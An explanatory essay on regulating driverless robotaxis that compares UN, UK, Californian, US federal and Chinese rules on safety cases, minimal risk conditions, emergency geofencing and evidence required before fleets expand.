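A safety case can become a formality, because the people who write it usually want to release the product. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft, which killed 14 people, found serious errors in the aircraft's safety case. People involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Independent assessment can protect against this, but only if the assessor has access to the evidence and can refuse to approve the case.

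### Whether a stop in a live lane should count

If the robotaxi detects the cable late and brakes, it may stop in a dark traffic lane. Whether stopping there counts as a minimal risk condition is disputed.

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (SAE International, 2021), also called J3016, is the source of the numbered levels of automation. It defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At level 3 a person must take over when the system prompts them, while at level 4 the system must reach the minimal risk condition itself.

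The definition of "minimal risk condition" requires only that risk be reduced, although the word "minimal" suggests the lowest possible risk. The British standards body, BSI, has used both meanings in its own vocabulary. Its *Minimal risk condition* (2020) includes a January version in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised" and a June version in which the aim is to "reduce the risk of a crash".

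The new UN rules use the term "mitigated risk condition", and Smith wrote after the San Francisco power cut that SAE might do the same. The new term is more accurate, but it also makes it easier to excuse stopping in a poor place. SAE appears to have a new edition of J3016, since a UN working group will discuss "SAE J3016-2026" in The Hague from 7 December, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules.

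Smith proposed splitting the term in two (Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 2022). The attainable condition is the safest state the car can reach given everything that has gone wrong, including faults in its driving system. The expected condition is the safest state the same car could reach in the same surroundings if its driving system were working.

If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic or a blizzard blocks a narrow road, no driver could reach the shoulder, so a stop in the lane meets both definitions. But if a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the system may be unable to tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may be the best it can do, but the driving system has still failed because the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder. By the same reasoning, a car that stops for the cable and then waits in the lane has failed if a working system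 could have pulled in to a clear kerb.

Smith argues that the present definition of the minimal risk condition is circular. If it is whatever the system can manage, any system that can stop at all always reaches it, and nothing separates level 4 from level 3. He admits that it can be hard to draw a line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle, since the part that applies the brakes, for example, could belong to either.

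A rule against stopping in a live lane could also encourage cars to move when they should stay still, as Cruise's car did with a woman underneath it. Smith's proposal is better because it can handle that case: the expected condition depends on the car's surroundings, including anyone under it. A car could still stop in its lane when it had no safer option, but the maker would have to count the stop as a failure if the driving system caused it.

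The UN group has not adopted such a floor. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises draft guidance that lists stopping in the lane as a possible end state, along with stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot. SAE told the group that a system leaving its domain must aim to stop in a safe location (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). But SAE also said that the regulation does not require a report when a car reaches the condition in an unsafe place (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). If SAE is right, a robotaxi that stopped in front of an ambulance could count as a success. In September 2026, the UK listed the definition of the condition among the open questions.

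### The UN regulation

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules come in two versions (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Regulation 185 is for places that approve vehicles before sale, including the European Union, Japan and South Korea. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries such as the United States, China and Canada, which must each write it into national law before it is binding there.

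Regulation 185 is not yet in force. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) notified member countries that it would count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them objected. The earliest it could come into force is therefore the end of January 2027.

Before release, a maker must have the audited safety management system and safety case that the regulation requires, with evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. The maker must show that the system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". After release, the maker must report collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the operational design domain, among other events.

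The rules set few fixed performance figures, so they contain no general limit for rain or snow. The maker declares the weather and road conditions the system can handle, and draft guidance lets assessors test it within, at the edge of or outside those conditions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The same approach applies to work zones. This is flexible, but the result depends on how well the maker has described the conditions. Canada asked the public whether winter highways, rural roads and mixed traffic posed risks that the rules might miss, according to Electric Autonomy's *UN adopts first global rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

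At emergency scenes, the system needs a way to detect and follow instructions from police and similar officials. Under the draft guidance, a maker can rely on remote staff for this or let the officer drive the car. Remote staff were the bottleneck in San Francisco, so the rules should also cover what a car does when they don't answer. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UK has suggested the UN group consider such a requirement in its next phase of work.

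### The UK's careful and competent driver

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also requires automated vehicles to be approved before release. The government must publish safety principles that aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. In 2025, the government planned to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027, with pilot services before then.

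Beating the average driver may not be enough to meet this standard. Suppose average drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles, and a third of those happen because someone is drunk, tired or distracted. A careful driver would have about 2.7. A system with 3.2 would be 20% safer than average but fall short of the Act's standard.

It is less clear whether a system has to match a careful driver in every situation or only overall. A robotaxi could have a very low crash rate and still drive into a cable that any careful driver would avoid. Under guidance the UK has proposed for the UN version of the standard, makers could compare their system with either a model of a reference driver or a set of expected behaviours (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). The second approach is better suited to rare events, because it can reveal a missing behaviour even when the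 system performs well on average.

The Act has no detailed rules for floods or work zones. Instead, each vehicle's authorisation specifies where and in what circumstances it may drive itself. The Act also requires officials to consult the emergency services likely to be affected before they permit an automated passenger service.

### California's permits and emergency zones

California requires proof before release and has strong powers to intervene afterwards. Under rules adopted in April 2026, a company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to offer a commercial service. For cars, each test stage must cover at least 50,000 miles, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

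That mileage is too small to prove much about safety. If a surprise came up every 10,000 miles, a company would encounter about five. Even if nobody were hurt, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 60 injury crashes per million miles, about 16 times the human rate in Waymo's comparison. Testing can reveal a very bad system, but most of the proof of safety has to come from the safety case.

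The California DMV decided not to require a particular standard for the safety case because it considers that no single standard covers the whole system. It also asks companies to describe how the evidence supports the case, but does not require them to submit all of it, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. This saves reviewers from reading a mass of technical files but makes them rely heavily on the company's account. They can request more information and consult outside experts, and they should do both for a fleet of thousands of cars.

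California DMV's *Order to Adopt* is fairly specific about weather. It requires a company to list the conditions its cars can't handle reliably and to describe how the cars identify weather that calls for a minimal risk condition. The company must certify that its cars are "designed to be incapable" of driving themselves outside their domain, but it must also describe what they do if they end up there. Both requirements make sense because fog can arrive in the middle of a trip. The order gives moving clear of the traffic lanes only as an example of an acceptable response, so California has not adopted Smith's floor either.

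For work zones, a company must have a process for keeping its maps up to date as roads change. Detours are a particular problem for driverless trucks because they may lead outside the truck's domain. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) notes that such a truck may then need to reach a minimal risk condition.

The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. Local officials can now send companies an electronic boundary around an emergency (a geofence), and the companies have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave or avoid the area. Companies must also answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds, whereas one call during the power cut lasted 53 minutes. In the cable example, firefighters could close the street to every robotaxi, including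 those whose sensors would miss the cable.

The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction to its cars, which may take much longer to leave. The DMV changed the wording after commenters said its draft went beyond state law. Three days after the provisions took effect, dozens of Waymos got stuck near the Fourth of July fireworks. A boundary can keep more cars from entering such an area but can't clear a path for those already in traffic.

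Since July, California police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic rule, and the company must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The DMV can limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or operation in bad weather. A targeted limit, such as November's freeway ban, is often better than suspending a whole service.

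### US federal law

US federal law relies mainly on correcting problems after vehicles are released. Makers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and none of those standards tests whether a driving system can handle a flood, a work zone or an officer's hand signals. NHTSA can investigate a defect and order a recall, but usually only once there is evidence of a problem on the road.

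In July 2026 NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. The update may include chapters on work zones, emergency responders, remote assistance and safety cases, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The public can comment until 31 July 2027.

The SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill from early 2026, would require companies to prepare safety cases and raise the number of vehicles each maker can exempt from federal standards from 2,500 a year to 90,000. Congress appears not to have passed it by early December. Requiring safety cases would be an improvement, but a much weaker one if companies could expand their fleets without a regulator first approving the case.

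### China's permits

Chinese companies need official permission before they offer driverless rides, and much of the control is local. National guidelines from December 2023 let city governments approve taxis with no safety officer on board in designated areas, if there is at least one remote safety officer for every three cars. The 829 Waymos in San Francisco's blackout area would need 277 remote officers under that rule, compared with about 19 people at Waymo's national ratio in February. The two jobs may differ, but having that many people would make a backlog much less likely.

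The guidelines also call for emergency plans. Weather and road works are covered mainly through the conditions a system is designed for and the areas a city approves. China is preparing national rules based on the UN text but with more detailed provisions, according to a delegate's remarks recorded by GlobalAutoRegs. The authorities can also intervene after an incident, as they did when they halted new authorisations following the Wuhan stoppage.

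### Whether proof should come before expansion

People disagree about how much companies must prove about rare events before they expand, and about who should check that proof. Few in the industry argue for releasing cars with no proof at all. Favaro (2026), who works for Waymo, proposes criteria in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* for deciding whether a driving system is ready.

People who want more proof before deployment point out that floods, blackouts, closed lanes and school buses were all foreseeable. Fixing faults only after deployment also allows more harm as fleets grow. With five times as many cars, Waymo's school-bus fault would have caused roughly five times as many illegal passes before the company fixed it.

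Opponents of delay reply that it also leaves people hurt or killed, although nobody can identify them. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND modelled different release dates. They found that allowing automated cars when they were 10% safer than the average driver usually saved more lives than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Waymo's figures suggest a much larger advantage than 10%. If it added 16,000 cars with the same mileage per car and crash rate as its present fleet, they would have about 66 fewer injury crashes a week than human drivers over the same distance. Delaying those cars by three months would therefore mean about 860 more injury crashes. The true number would be lower, because some rides replace bus trips or walking and robotaxis drive many miles empty.

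The best argument against demanding proof is that "foreseeable" has no natural limit, so after any failure critics can say that the company should have foreseen it. Some events are also so rare that only a large fleet will meet them often enough to produce evidence, and a strict rule could prevent companies from ever collecting that evidence.

Regulators can keep a company's cars out of situations they can't yet handle without holding back the whole fleet. If such a situation makes up 5% of the company's driving, excluding it would reduce the number of injury crashes avoided each week from 66 to about 63. The reduction could be smaller, because the cars' average safety advantage may not hold in a situation they handle badly. For example, Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways, so it can't show that keeping the cars off freeways leads to more deaths.

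Requiring proof before expansion is therefore most reasonable when the expansion adds conditions that the existing record doesn't cover, such as freeways or snow. A company that adds more cars on familiar city streets needs less new evidence about ordinary driving, but it still needs new evidence about emergencies, because a company that can rescue 50 stranded cars may be unable to rescue 800. Companies could provide much of this evidence through drills with the fire department, without waiting for another blackout.
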